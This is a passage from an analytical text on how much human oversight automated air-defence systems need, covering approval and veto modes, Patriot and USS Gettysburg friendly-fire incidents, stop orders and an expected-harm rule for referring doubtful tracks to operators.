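Rules can conflict, so the crew also needs an order of precedence. If a second rule forbids firing inside a corridor for friendly aircraft, it should normally outrank the first. Otherwise, an aircraft with a broken transponder could be in danger even if it followed the corridor correctly. Sharp limits can also cause false matches. If the radar's speed estimate can be off by 5 metres per second, an aircraft flying at 197 may briefly appear as 202 and match the rule. The designers could require a track to match on several sweeps in a row, which would add a delay of a few seconds.

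A person decides to activate a firing rule, but that decision does not approve a particular shot. If the crew does nothing, the system does not fire before the rule is activated, but afterwards it fires at any track that matches the rule. For those tracks, the ship is in veto mode if someone is watching and has time to object, and in unsupervised mode otherwise.

### Ukraine's automated interceptors

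In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a new interceptor drone had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* reports his statement that a member of Brave1, the government's cluster of defence developers, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process "from drone launch to the destruction of the Shahed", the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine makes the same claim in *Next-generation interceptors*.

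In both statements, the operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the attack. The system then flies the drone to the target, recognises it and homes in. Fedorov described the human part as one click, according to UNIAN's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини*, and no drone takes off without that click.

This is approval mode, no matter how much of the flying the software does. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* describes the interceptors as working without human control, but also reports that operators still decide which drone to engage. The 95 per cent figure doesn't help settle the point, because it is unclear whether it counts steps, time or effort, and in Fedorov's wording the process begins at launch, after the person has chosen the target.

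The automation changes what the approval covers. The operator approves a track on a map, and the drone later has to find the same object with its own sensors. If a light aircraft were flying near the Shahed, the operator could choose the right track and the drone could still hit the aircraft if its software picked the wrong object. TechRadar notes that no independent technical evaluation is public, so people outside the programme don't know how reliably the software picks the right one.

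With another Ukrainian interceptor, SkyFall's P1-SUN, the pilot hands over control later. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration in which the onboard system spotted a replica Shahed well before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. When the pilot let go of the controls, the drone flew itself towards the target. Letting go counts as approval, provided that the pilot has looked at what is inside the square, because the pilot flew the drone to that point and chose when to release it. It looks like veto mode because the attack then continues without further action from the pilot. SkyFall claims dozens of such assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

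UNIAN also quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, as saying interceptor drones were bringing down about half of Russia's Shaheds, up from 10 per cent the previous winter. His figure covers interceptor drones in general, so it does not show how well the automated ones perform.

### Skapion's two settings

Skapion, an Israeli start-up founded in late 2025, presented a defence against drone swarms in Washington in October 2026. Its software combines sensor data, ranks threats, assigns interceptors and manages engagements. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Skapion to test low-cost autonomous anti-drone swarm system in coming weeks*, the company says the system can run autonomously from end to end or with a single operator "in the loop", depending on the customer's policy. CHIP, a Polish technology site, describes the second option as supervision by one operator.

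Those two descriptions suggest different modes. "In the loop" usually implies that the operator approves shots, while "supervision" could mean only that the operator can stop them. The public descriptions do not show which mode the system uses, and a buyer would need to know what it does while its one operator is looking elsewhere.

The company claims that the system can engage more than 100 drones simultaneously, which makes it hard to believe that an operator approves each shot. At 10 seconds per track, one operator would need nearly 17 minutes to check 100 drones, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 50 km. Unless the sensors can detect drones that far away, an operator facing 100 at once would have to approve shots in groups, rely on a veto or check each drone for much less than 10 seconds.

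Skapion also claims an interception rate above 97 per cent. As of 14 October it had not yet held its first live-fire test, which it planned for the following weeks with up to 50 interceptors. CHIP points out that such a test could not confirm that the system can engage more than 100 targets, and that even at 97 per cent an average of three in every 100 drones would get through. Skapion said in its 9 July announcement, carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026), that it was still developing the system to support "hundreds of simultaneous engagements".

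The reason for building such a system is drone speed, which is easier to check. Ido Bar-On, Skapion's chief executive, told reporters on 13 October that more than half of Russia's drones of this type had switched from propellers to jet engines over the previous three months and now flew at 350 to 600 km/h (Felstead, 2026, *AUSA 2026*). With the depot's other numbers unchanged, a crew would have 74 seconds to decide at 350 km/h and 18 seconds at 600 km/h, compared with 200 seconds for the slow drones. Bar-On has an interest in describing the threat as severe, but if the speeds are right, crews have much less time to approve a shot.

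In a demonstration by the American company Fortem Technologies, its software sent five interceptor drones against five incoming ones and caught them all, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*. Fortem says that the software planned and coordinated every interception without any human involvement. That does not settle whether a safety officer could have stopped the test, which would make it veto mode. The targets were flying pre-programmed missions, so the demonstration also did not test whether the software can tell an attacker from a bystander.

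### Hard cases

Suppose the depot's operator selects forty tracks on the screen and approves them all with one click. This is approval mode, because nothing fires without the click. But if the operator spends ten seconds on the forty tracks, that is a quarter of a second each, so the operator has judged the direction, speed and spacing of the group rather than each track. If each track had an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmless, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that the group contained at least one harmless object. The operator might find that object by checking each track, but approving the whole group sends an interceptor at it.

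It also matters whether the software can add tracks to the list after the operator's click. If the click covers only the forty tracks on the screen, a forty-first that joins them a moment later needs its own approval. If it covers "the raid", and the software may add any track that flies nearby, the operator has activated a rule, and the crew can at most veto shots at the added tracks. A crew that believes it has approved firing at forty drones may then also have approved firing at a rescue helicopter flying the same way.

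Suppose the commander allows the system to fire at everything inside a zone over the water for ten minutes. This differs from approving individual shots because the radar may not have detected some of the targets yet. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 36 km in ten minutes, so one that started far beyond the depot's 15 km radar range could still enter the zone before the time ran out. While the order lasts, the zone is in veto mode if somebody is watching and has time to object, and unsupervised otherwise. The time limit is still valuable because, once it expires, the system again holds fire if the crew does nothing.

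An operator's ability to use a veto depends less on the length of the countdown than on how long they have between first getting useful information about a track and the last moment to object. If a check takes ten seconds and the track appears on screen only when a two-second countdown starts, the system is effectively firing unsupervised. If the operator has already watched the track for a minute, two seconds may be enough to press a button. Even a long countdown doesn't give the operator enough time to check each track if twenty countdowns start together.

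The last case is a system that changes mode as the attack grows. For example, a system might need approval to fire while it is following ten tracks or fewer, and switch itself to veto mode above that number. With nine tracks, an operator who is unsure about one can leave it alone, and the system will hold fire. If two more drones appear, the system can fire at that track unless the operator vetoes the shot. An operator who has missed the change will believe that the system is still holding fire. An enemy could also trigger the change by sending a few cheap decoys.

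Describing a system as needing human approval is misleading if it needs approval only in small attacks. If a person has to confirm the switch out of approval mode in a larger attack, the crew at least knows about it. The designers could also apply the switch only to tracks labelled "hostile", so that doubtful tracks would stay in approval mode however many drones arrived.

### How much judgement can move into the rules

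In all these cases, people make a decision early that covers shots they will not examine one by one. There is a good argument for this, because in a large attack an operator may be tired and has only seconds per track. The people who write the rules have days to consult lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers, and to argue about what the depot is worth and how much risk to accept.

A crew can also test a rule, which is hard to do with a snap judgement. Suppose the depot's crew has a month of radar recordings with 3,000 friendly and civilian flights. They can run the rule against the recordings and count how many of those flights the system would have shot at. If it would have shot at two, they can rewrite the rule before anyone dies. If it would have shot at none, the true rate of such errors is probably below about one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. But the recordings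 come from peacetime. During an attack, pilots divert, transponders fail and rescue helicopters take off, so the real rate may be higher.

Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. Bode and Watts describe two influential proposals from 2020, one by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Both count limits on target types and on where and how long a system operates as forms of human control, but neither treats these limits as enough without a person who supervises the system and can intervene.

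Bode and Watts argue that limits set beforehand must not outweigh the judgement of the person using the system at the time. They say that person needs to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation and be able to question the system's choice. Someone who writes a rule days before an attack may understand very well how the system picks targets, but cannot understand a situation that does not exist yet.

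A rescue helicopter near the depot illustrates this objection. It is returning from a search at sea, flying low at about the speed of a drone, and lightning has knocked out its transponder. It therefore matches a sensible rule against drones from the sea. The people writing the rules could add an exception for slow, low aircraft without a transponder, but that would spare the drones as well. They could add one for helicopters if the sensors could recognise them reliably, but that would not cover the next unforeseen case.

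An operator looking at the same radar picture might shoot the helicopter too. The operator does better than the rule only with information the rule cannot use, such as a camera image or a call from the coastguard. If no such information arrives in time, leaving the decision to the operator helps little and, under saturation, means missing chances to fire at real drones.

An operator who misjudges one track may get the next one right, but a faulty firing rule applies to every track that matches it until somebody turns it off. If five friendly drones fly home in formation and match the rule, the system may fire at all five before anyone understands why. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that in systems with no human in control, brittle automation could cause errors that lead to cascading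 failures.

The compromise suggested for the depot, in which rules handle the clear matches and a person decides the odd ones, suits the forty-first object. It does not help the helicopter, because the sensors cannot tell it from a drone and so the system never refers it to the operator. Small zones and short time limits give some protection in that case, because fewer unexpected aircraft will then fly into a zone while a rule is active.

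## Kinds of stop and what each one halts

A time limit on the firing zone could save the rescue helicopter without anyone noticing it, if the limit ran out before the helicopter arrived. An operator could also save it by cancelling the shot after a call from the coastguard. Or the system could pause and ask about it, if something in the track made it do so. These are examples of a fixed limit, an operator's veto and a handover, which differ in who decides, when, and on what information:

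| Kind of stop | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Commanders and planners | Hours or weeks before the attack | Maps, flight routes and intelligence, but nothing about the particular object |
| Handover | The operator or a higher headquarters | When the system pauses and asks | The track, plus whatever the person can find out in time |
| Operator's veto | The operator or a commander who is monitoring the battery | At any moment until it is too late to stop the weapon | Whatever the person has noticed, including things the sensors cannot detect |

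### Fixed limits

A fixed limit lets the system fire only under conditions that people set beforehand. US commanders publish many such limits in an airspace control order, which applies for a set period. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), the order can include zones for missile batteries, zones for fighters and minimum-risk routes for friendly aircraft. Where a missile zone and a fighter zone overlap on the map, planners can separate them by altitude.

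Commanders can also give up this separation and let missiles and fighters engage targets in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this appropriate only if commanders are highly confident in their picture of the sky and can keep missiles from targeting friendly fighters. One reason they give is that stopping low-flying cruise missiles may require every available weapon, even at some risk to friendly aircraft.

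Other limits depend on the type of target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs, short-range crews can decide for themselves to fire at cruise missiles and drones, but a sector commander or someone higher normally decides whether to fire at enemy aircraft. Under that rule, the depot's crew could fire at the forty-first object if it were a hostile drone, but if it might be a light aircraft, they would have to ask first.

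Crossing a boundary can also put a crew on alert without permitting it to fire. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes prohibited airspace over two US Navy submarine bases, where the entry of an aircraft alerts the security force. The boundary also keeps harmless traffic away, which makes any aircraft inside it more suspicious.

A fixed limit works even if the crew is overloaded, and equally well whether six drones attack or six hundred. But it applies to every object alike. If planners forbid firing wherever wreckage could land on a hospital, the system also can't fire there at a drone that is about to hit the hospital.

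### Handovers

In a handover, the system pauses an engagement and passes the decision to a person. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's term "trading control" for passing a task between person and machine. A Patriot crew trades control to the computer by switching to automatic mode, and a handover trades it back. Choosing the conditions that trigger a handover is a separate and difficult design problem.

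They also have to choose what the operator sees. A flashing symbol marked "unknown" is less useful than a message that gives the reason for the pause, the seconds left and what the system will do if nobody answers. At the depot, the message might read "No reply, no flight plan, 140 seconds to last shot, holding fire."

Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters, which may be far away, for permission to engage each track. They say this reduces the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force, when identification is difficult, the lowest level allowed to authorise a shot may be a control and reporting centre, a radar headquarters that manages a whole sector. Decisions on the most doubtful tracks may therefore take the longest.

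That delay may be worthwhile, because the headquarters can see more of the sky and may have the flight plan that the battery lacks. If asking takes 30 seconds, the depot's crew has time to ask about a drone flying at 50 metres per second, which leaves 200 seconds to decide, but not about one flying at 150 metres per second, which leaves about 27.

The same Air Force publication quotes Benjamin Lambeth, a historian of air power, on how this went wrong in air strikes on Afghanistan after 2001. New technology sometimes passed information from sensors to weapons in minutes instead of hours. But so many requests went to senior officers for approval that the whole process took longer, and fast-moving targets sometimes escaped. A delay in attacking those ground targets usually meant a missed opportunity, whereas a similar delay in air defence would let more drones and missiles through.

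### Operator's vetoes

An operator's veto is a stop made without a prompt from the system. Of the three kinds of stop, only the veto can catch a mistake not anticipated in the planning or the software, but somebody has to notice the mistake. An operator can also veto in approval mode, by cancelling a shot after approving it.

The veto can come from above the battery. Under what the Joint Chiefs call decentralised control, units engage targets without asking permission for each one, while a higher headquarters monitors them and steps in when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft. A sector commander who recognises the forty-first object as a scheduled flight could therefore stop the shot even if the depot's operator was busy.

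A veto also needs a point in the sequence where it can take effect. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators few points where they can influence an engagement. The setting is mostly all or nothing, so a crew that wants to change one decision may have to stop much more than that.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

US air defence units work under a standing order called the weapons control status, which sets how certain they must be about a target before they fire. The Joint Chiefs define three levels:

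- **Weapons free**: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly. This is the least restrictive status.
- **Weapons tight**: units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold**: units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

These definitions come from the 2017 edition of the doctrine, but the Air Force's 2025 advisory still lists weapons control status among a commander's tools.

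The depot's crew has identified forty tracks as hostile and one as unknown. Under weapons free, it may fire at all forty-one. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at the forty hostile ones. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or when ordered to. Weapons free does not require the crew to fire, so it can still leave the unknown track alone.

The difference between weapons free and weapons tight is largest when many aircraft are in the sky. In the earlier example, 29 of 200 aircraft sent no reply, and 19 of those were harmless. If the crew had no other evidence, it could fire at all 29 under weapons free but at none of them under weapons tight, unless its rules treated silence as proof of hostility.

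A commander can set different statuses for different weapons, areas and threats. For example, key government buildings may have a weapons free zone around them while the surrounding area is on hold. US forces generally announce a change by voice or text chat instead of sending it through the data link that carries tracks, so a crew that misses the message may keep working under the old status.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the self-defence exception may or may not cover the defence of others, depending on the commander's instructions. A battery on weapons hold beside a hospital could therefore be allowed to shoot at a drone diving on its own launchers but need an order to shoot at one diving on the hospital.

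### Orders that interrupt firing

A weapons control status stays in force until someone changes it. For quicker changes during a battle, commanders use fire control orders. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire at a particular target. The Joint Chiefs define two orders that interrupt firing:

- **Cease engagement**, or **cease fire**: units stop the firing sequence against a designated target. They may keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight carry on to intercept it.
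- **Hold fire**: an emergency order to stop firing. Units must also prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting, if that is technically possible.

Suppose an interceptor is 30 seconds from the forty-first object when a pilot finally answers the radio. If the commander calls "cease fire", the interceptor keeps going under this definition. The right order is "hold fire", which requires the crew to try to stop the interceptor.

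The terms for these stops are easy to confuse. On a rifle range, "cease fire" means everyone must stop shooting, but in US air defence it can apply to one target. "Weapons hold" is a standing status that still permits self-defence, while the similar-sounding "hold fire" is an emergency order. *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a US list of code words, defines "abort" as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission, but this definition does not specify what should happen to a missile already in the air. Hawley uses "abort" for stopping a Patriot missile in flight. Units that have not worked together need to agree on the meanings before an attack, because they may have only seconds to act on an order.

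### The last moment at which a stop can work

The forty-first object flies at 50 metres per second, so the depot's battery can fire at it until 200 seconds after detection. If it fires then, the interceptor arrives at 260 seconds. The cost of a stop rises along the way:

| Stage | What can still stop the engagement | What the stop costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | Any of the three kinds | Very little, because no weapon is waiting for this target |
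| After assignment, before launch | Any of the three kinds | Time on a launch channel, if the system has reserved one |
| In flight | A veto, if the crew can still control the interceptor; a limit or handover, if designers built it into the guidance | An interceptor and the time it has spent in the air |
| After impact | Any of the three kinds, but only to prevent another shot | A surviving attacker may get through |

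Stopping after the first shot cannot help anyone already killed, but it can protect friendly aircraft if that shot missed or hit only the first of several flying together. If a pilot calls for help after the first hit, an immediate stop can save the others.

A crew can stop an interceptor in flight only if the crew can still influence it and the interceptor can still avoid the target. Some missiles receive steering commands from the ground, so a crew could in principle send them away from the target or order them to self-destruct. Others home in on the battery's own radar signal reflected off the target, and have nothing to follow if the battery stops illuminating the target. A missile that steers by its own seeker and has no radio link is beyond the crew's control once it leaves the launcher. An interceptor drone with a working link can turn away and may be reusable.

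Official documents rarely specify which weapons a crew can stop in this way. The Joint Chiefs apply the phrase "if technically possible" to all weapons and name none, while Hawley's account of Patriot is unusually specific. A missile that misses or self-destructs still falls to the ground. The Joint Chiefs tell planners to consider falling debris from interceptions, and debris from an aborted shot can be just as dangerous.

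A bullet has no receiver and no way to steer. Once it leaves the barrel, its path depends on its speed and direction, gravity and the air. Some air defence shells destroy themselves after a set time to protect people on the ground, but the operator cannot bring that moment forward. If a gun fires 50 shells a second and each takes 2 seconds to reach the target, 100 shells are already in the air when the operator realises that the target is friendly. If the operator then takes one second to release the trigger, the gun fires another 50. The stop prevents further firing but does not affect those 150 shells.

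A crew that can stop an interceptor in flight can reverse its decision after launch. If an abort takes 5 seconds to work, the depot's crew could fire at 200 seconds and still call off the shot at 255. That gives it 55 more seconds to reach the pilot, but uses up an interceptor and keeps a channel busy. The abort also has to be reliable. If it failed one time in 20 and every shot otherwise hit, a crew that fired at 20 harmless aircraft and tried to abort each shot would destroy one of them on average.

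### What a stop leaves running

A stop can cover one track, one weapon or a whole battery. Patriot's two friendly fire shootdowns in 2003 show why the exact scope matters. After the first, in which a Tornado was lost, a standby order covered the launchers but left the automatic engagement setting on. Patriot then shot down a US Navy F-18.

According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the firing units were still in automatic mode, returning the launchers to ready also launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

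An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Whoever is right about the officer, a different design could have made the mistake less likely. For example, returning a launcher to ready could cancel any waiting engagement, so that the system would need a new order to fire.

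Under saturation, a stop that covers too much can leave more drones unengaged. Suppose the depot's battery is firing automatically at the 40 drones, which all arrived together, and has mistakenly included the forty-first object among its first ten targets. Thirty seconds after launch, the operator recognises the error. If the operator stops only that engagement, the battery still has time to fire at 39 of the 40 drones. If the operator instead orders the whole battery to hold fire for 30 seconds, and the crew destroys all ten interceptors in flight, only three rounds of ten shots remain, enough to engage 30 drones. Both stops save the aircraft, but the wider one leaves ten drones unengaged instead of one.

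The wider stop may still be right if the operator does not know which interceptor is heading for the friendly aircraft, or suspects that the whole air picture is wrong. For instance, if interference is creating false tracks, the system may fire at others after the operator cancels one shot.

A stop can block firing while the radar keeps tracking. The crew can then watch whether the object turns away, and can fire quickly if it proves hostile. If the system drops its tracks during the stop, the computer in the depot example needs another 20 seconds to rebuild them. Against drones flying at 150 metres per second, that would use up most of the time available for a decision.

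### When nobody answers

A system that prompts the operator with a question also needs a rule for what to do if there is no answer. The operator may still be thinking, dealing with another track, or dead, and the computer may be unable to distinguish these cases. An "I'm checking" button could at least show that somebody had seen the question.

Under US doctrine, if a firing unit loses all communication with its headquarters, the unit's commander takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets but remains bound by the rules and weapons control status already in force. Losing contact therefore does not give a battery on weapons tight permission to fire at unknown tracks.

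Suppose an unidentified track is 20 seconds from a hospital, flying at 50 metres per second. A gun beside the hospital must destroy it at least 500 metres away, and the shells take 2 seconds to travel that far, so the system has 8 seconds to fire in time. It prompts the operator, who does not respond.

If the default is to hold fire, a drone will hit the hospital. If the default is to fire, the gun may shoot down an air ambulance bringing in a patient. Passing the decision to another crew takes time. If the system waits 3 seconds before passing it on, the second crew has 5 seconds left for a check that takes 10. Unless that crew was already watching the track, it can only guess, and the system still needs a default in case the second crew doesn't answer either.

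Passing the decision to another crew could work well if there are two minutes to spare. But both crews must know which of them has the decision, or each may leave it to the other. When US commanders temporarily transfer authority, the Joint Chiefs want the person giving it up, the person receiving it and the units below them to acknowledge the change. To do this in a few seconds, crews would need to rehearse it or set up an automatic transfer in advance.

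The calculation used earlier for the depot can help a commander choose between holding and firing as the default. Suppose a drone would kill 30 people in the hospital, an air ambulance carries three, and the gun always hits without hurting anyone on the ground. Holding and firing then lead to the same expected number of deaths when the chance that an unidentified object is hostile is about 9 per cent. On a quiet night, perhaps one in 100 unidentified objects near the hospital is hostile, but during a heavy raid it might be half.

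That seems to favour holding fire on quiet nights and shooting during raids, although a raid may also bring more air ambulances to the hospital, and some may arrive without a flight plan. The commander therefore needs an estimate for aircraft approaching this hospital, not for the whole sky. An enemy may also exploit the default by sending decoys to occupy the operator. The decoys can protect the drones behind them if the gun holds fire when the operator doesn't respond, or make the gun more dangerous to ambulances if it fires by default.

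### Why switching off is not always safe

Many machines are safe when they stop. If a worker's sleeve catches in a factory press, the emergency button should stop the press. Stopping for a false alarm mainly means lost production, so it makes sense to let anyone press the button and to have the machine stop if its control link fails.

An air defence system is different because switching it off does not stop the attackers. It is more like a hospital ventilator in this respect. A faulty ventilator can injure a patient, but switching it off without another way to help the patient breathe can kill them. If the gun beside the hospital stops, an attacking drone will still arrive in 20 seconds, and the people in its path will be in more danger because of the stop.

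After the F-18 was shot down in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule protected friendly aircraft from another mistaken launch, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. He considers it lucky that the units faced no more ballistic missiles in that campaign.

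## What should trigger a stop

The 2003 ban on Patriot firing covered every target, so nobody had to define which targets were doubtful. A stop that applies only to doubtful tracks needs a precise trigger, and designers have to build it from conditions a computer can check. A computer can compare two speeds, look up a label or count the tracks waiting for an operator, but it cannot measure whether a situation is "complex".

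### Six conditions a computer can test

The depot numbers in this table are invented. A classifier is software that gives each track a label, such as "attack drone" or "light aircraft", and a probability that the label is right.

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Sensors disagree | Radar and camera give speeds more than 20 metres per second apart |
| Identity is unresolved | The label is still "unknown" 60 seconds after detection |
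| A corridor or friendly aircraft is close | The track is within 2 km of either |
| Behaviour fits no known threat | Speed, height and course match none of the stored threat profiles |
| Classifier confidence is low | The best label has a probability below 95 per cent |
| The operator's queue is too long | More than ten tracks are waiting for a decision |

Comparing two sensors can expose a mistake that neither would reveal alone. If the depot's radar data fit a drone but the camera shows a cockpit, the system should not fire on the radar's evidence. This check works only if the computer can combine the data. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed combat identification among Patriot's main shortfalls in the 2003 war. SpaceNews reports from the board's summary that an inability to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors contributed to the friendly fire. Sensors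 also disagree for unimportant reasons. If two drones fly close together, the radar may follow one and the camera the other, and the system then pauses over two hostile targets.

An unresolved identity seems the most obvious reason to wait, but a trigger based only on the label "unknown" fails once somebody replaces that label with a wrong one. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that both jets had been labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that a friendly track had also been falsely identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. A better trigger would also check what new evidence justified a change of label.

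Identification equipment can fail without anyone noticing. Investigators blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a false belief that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working. The watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions worked, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 had probably lost power to its IFF equipment, though the equipment seemed normal to the crew.

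A battery can test its own side of the exchange by checking whether aircraft it knows to be friendly reply. If nine in ten friendly aircraft normally reply, the chance that six would all fail to do so by coincidence is one in a million. If that happens, the battery's own equipment is almost certainly at fault, and a missing reply from any other aircraft is very weak evidence that it is hostile. This check would not find a fault aboard a single aircraft, such as the Tornado's.

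A test for nearby friendly aircraft can measure the distance only to aircraft on the computer's list. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone. The official statement in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* described the drone as "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the border agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight.

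The test for unfamiliar behaviour fails if the threat profiles are too broad. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the wide criteria for that class had contributed to the loss. The criteria were wide because they covered missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A friendly aircraft can match a profile this broad, in which case the system doesn't pause. Narrower profiles would make the system pause at every new model of drone. Designers could also store profiles of harmless aircraft and make the system pause when a track matches both a threat profile and a harmless one.

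Low classifier confidence is the easiest condition to program, but the test misses every track about which the software is confidently wrong.

A long queue differs from the other conditions because it gives no information about the object. If the system held fire whenever more than ten tracks were waiting, a large attack would switch off the defence. It makes more sense for a long queue to alert a second crew or reduce the number of new referrals. In veto mode, a long queue also means that the operator can no longer object in time, so a commander may need to decide whether firing should continue without supervision. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that software should estimate its users' cognitive load, and warns against sending cases to people as if they never tired.

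### When to refer a track to a person

A trigger shows that there is some doubt about a track, but it does not follow that asking a person will help. Suppose the system can either fire at once or refer the track, meaning that it hands the decision to the operator. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the object is not hostile.
- *F* is the harm of a wrong shot.
- *H* is the harm of a leaker.
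- *a* is the chance that the operator judges correctly.
- *d* is the chance that waiting makes a correct shot too late.

If an immediate shot always hits, firing at once does harm only when the object is harmless. The expected harm is therefore *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the object is harmless and *F* is the harm done by shooting a harmless object.

A referral can go wrong in three ways. The operator may fire at a harmless object, which adds *p* × (1 − *a*) × *F* to the expected harm. The operator may spare a hostile one, which adds (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *H*. Or the operator may correctly decide to fire at a hostile object but do so too late, which adds (1 − *p*) × *a* × *d* × *H*. The system should refer the track if these three amounts add up to less than *p* × *F*. Taking *p* × (1 − *a*) × *F* from both sides leaves a simpler rule:

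refer if *p* × *a* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × *d*] × *H*

The left side is the harm the operator prevents by sparing harmless objects. The right side is the harm from hostile objects that get through because the system referred the decision to the operator.

In this example, *p* is 0.01, roughly the chance that a silent aircraft was harmless in the closed sky described earlier. *F* is 100 times *H*, as it would be if a drone or missile that got through killed two people on average and a wrong shot brought down an airliner with 200 aboard.

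In calm conditions the operator judges nine tracks in ten correctly and is rarely late, so *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05. The left side is 0.01 × 0.9 × 100, or 0.90, and the right side is 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.045), or 0.14, both in units of *H*. The left side is larger, so the system should refer the track.

Under saturation the operator is hurried and often late, so *a* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5. The left side falls to 0.60, and the right side rises to 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.69. The system should now fire. The doubt about the object is still 1 per cent, but the operator is now less likely to resolve it correctly and in time.

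This rule leaves out a third option, which is to leave the track alone without asking anyone. Its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The three options compare as follows, again in units of *H*:

| Conditions | Fire at once | Refer | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Saturation | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.99 |

Referring a doubtful track to a human is by far the best choice in calm conditions but the worst under saturation. Even then, firing is no better than leaving the track alone, because a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm by firing is about as bad as a near-certain loss of one unit by not firing. A saturated battery has fewer shots than targets, so it would do better to put the doubtful track at the bottom of its list and fire at a clearly identified drone.

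The rule also assumes that a mistaken shot can hit a harmless aircraft however late it is fired. That is reasonable if an interceptor can still catch the aircraft after it has passed over the depot. Designers could make the system cancel any request to fire once the decision window has closed. In the saturation example, this would cancel half of the operator's mistaken shots and cut the expected harm of referral from 1.09 to 0.89, below that of either alternative. Cancelling late shots would not weaken the defence, because they are by definition too late to stop a drone.

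### Changing the harm of a wrong shot

The answer under saturation was close, so a different value of *F* can reverse it. The other numbers stay the same in this table:

| Harm of a wrong shot | Calm | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 10*H* | 0.09 against 0.14: fire | 0.06 against 0.69: fire |
| 100*H* | 0.90 against 0.14: refer | 0.60 against 0.69: fire |
| 200*H* | 1.80 against 0.14: refer | 1.20 against 0.69: refer |

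The tipping points for *F* are about 16*H* in calm conditions and 116*H* under saturation, so the attack changes the decision only when *F* lies between them. In the depot's first example, a leaker would have killed 10 people and a wrong shot 90, so *F* was 9*H*. With a doubt of 1 per cent, the rule would favour firing at once even in calm conditions.

Adding the option of leaving the track alone changes the best choice in the last row. When *F* is 200*H* under saturation, the expected harm is 2.00*H* for firing, 1.49*H* for referral and 0.99*H* for leaving the track alone. Referral is not the best of the three for any value of *F* under saturation, unless the system cancels late shots. Firing is best when *F* is below 99*H*, and leaving the track alone is best above that. In calm conditions, referral is best when *F* is between about 16*H* and about 850*H*.

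An operator who is right six times in ten and late half the time therefore adds nothing to a decision that planners could have made in advance. Experiments are needed to establish whether real operators perform that badly under load, and designers need values of *a* and *d* from their own crews before relying on the rule.

### How far to trust the classifier

The value of *p* usually has to come from a classifier, so the rule depends on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Among 1,000 tracks that it labels hostile with 99 per cent confidence, about 10 should turn out to be harmless. If 50 are harmless, the classifier is overconfident and *p* is 0.05 rather than 0.01. Under saturation with *F* at 100*H*, the left side of the rule would then be 3.0 instead of 0.60, and firing at once would be a bad mistake.

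A much smaller error would reverse the answer, because the two sides of the rule are equal at a *p* of about 0.0115. To tell a true rate of 1 per cent from one of 1.15 per cent, the designers would need about 17,000 tracks with that score whose real identities were later confirmed. They are unlikely to have that many from actual attacks, so the rule gives no real guidance when the two sides are this close.

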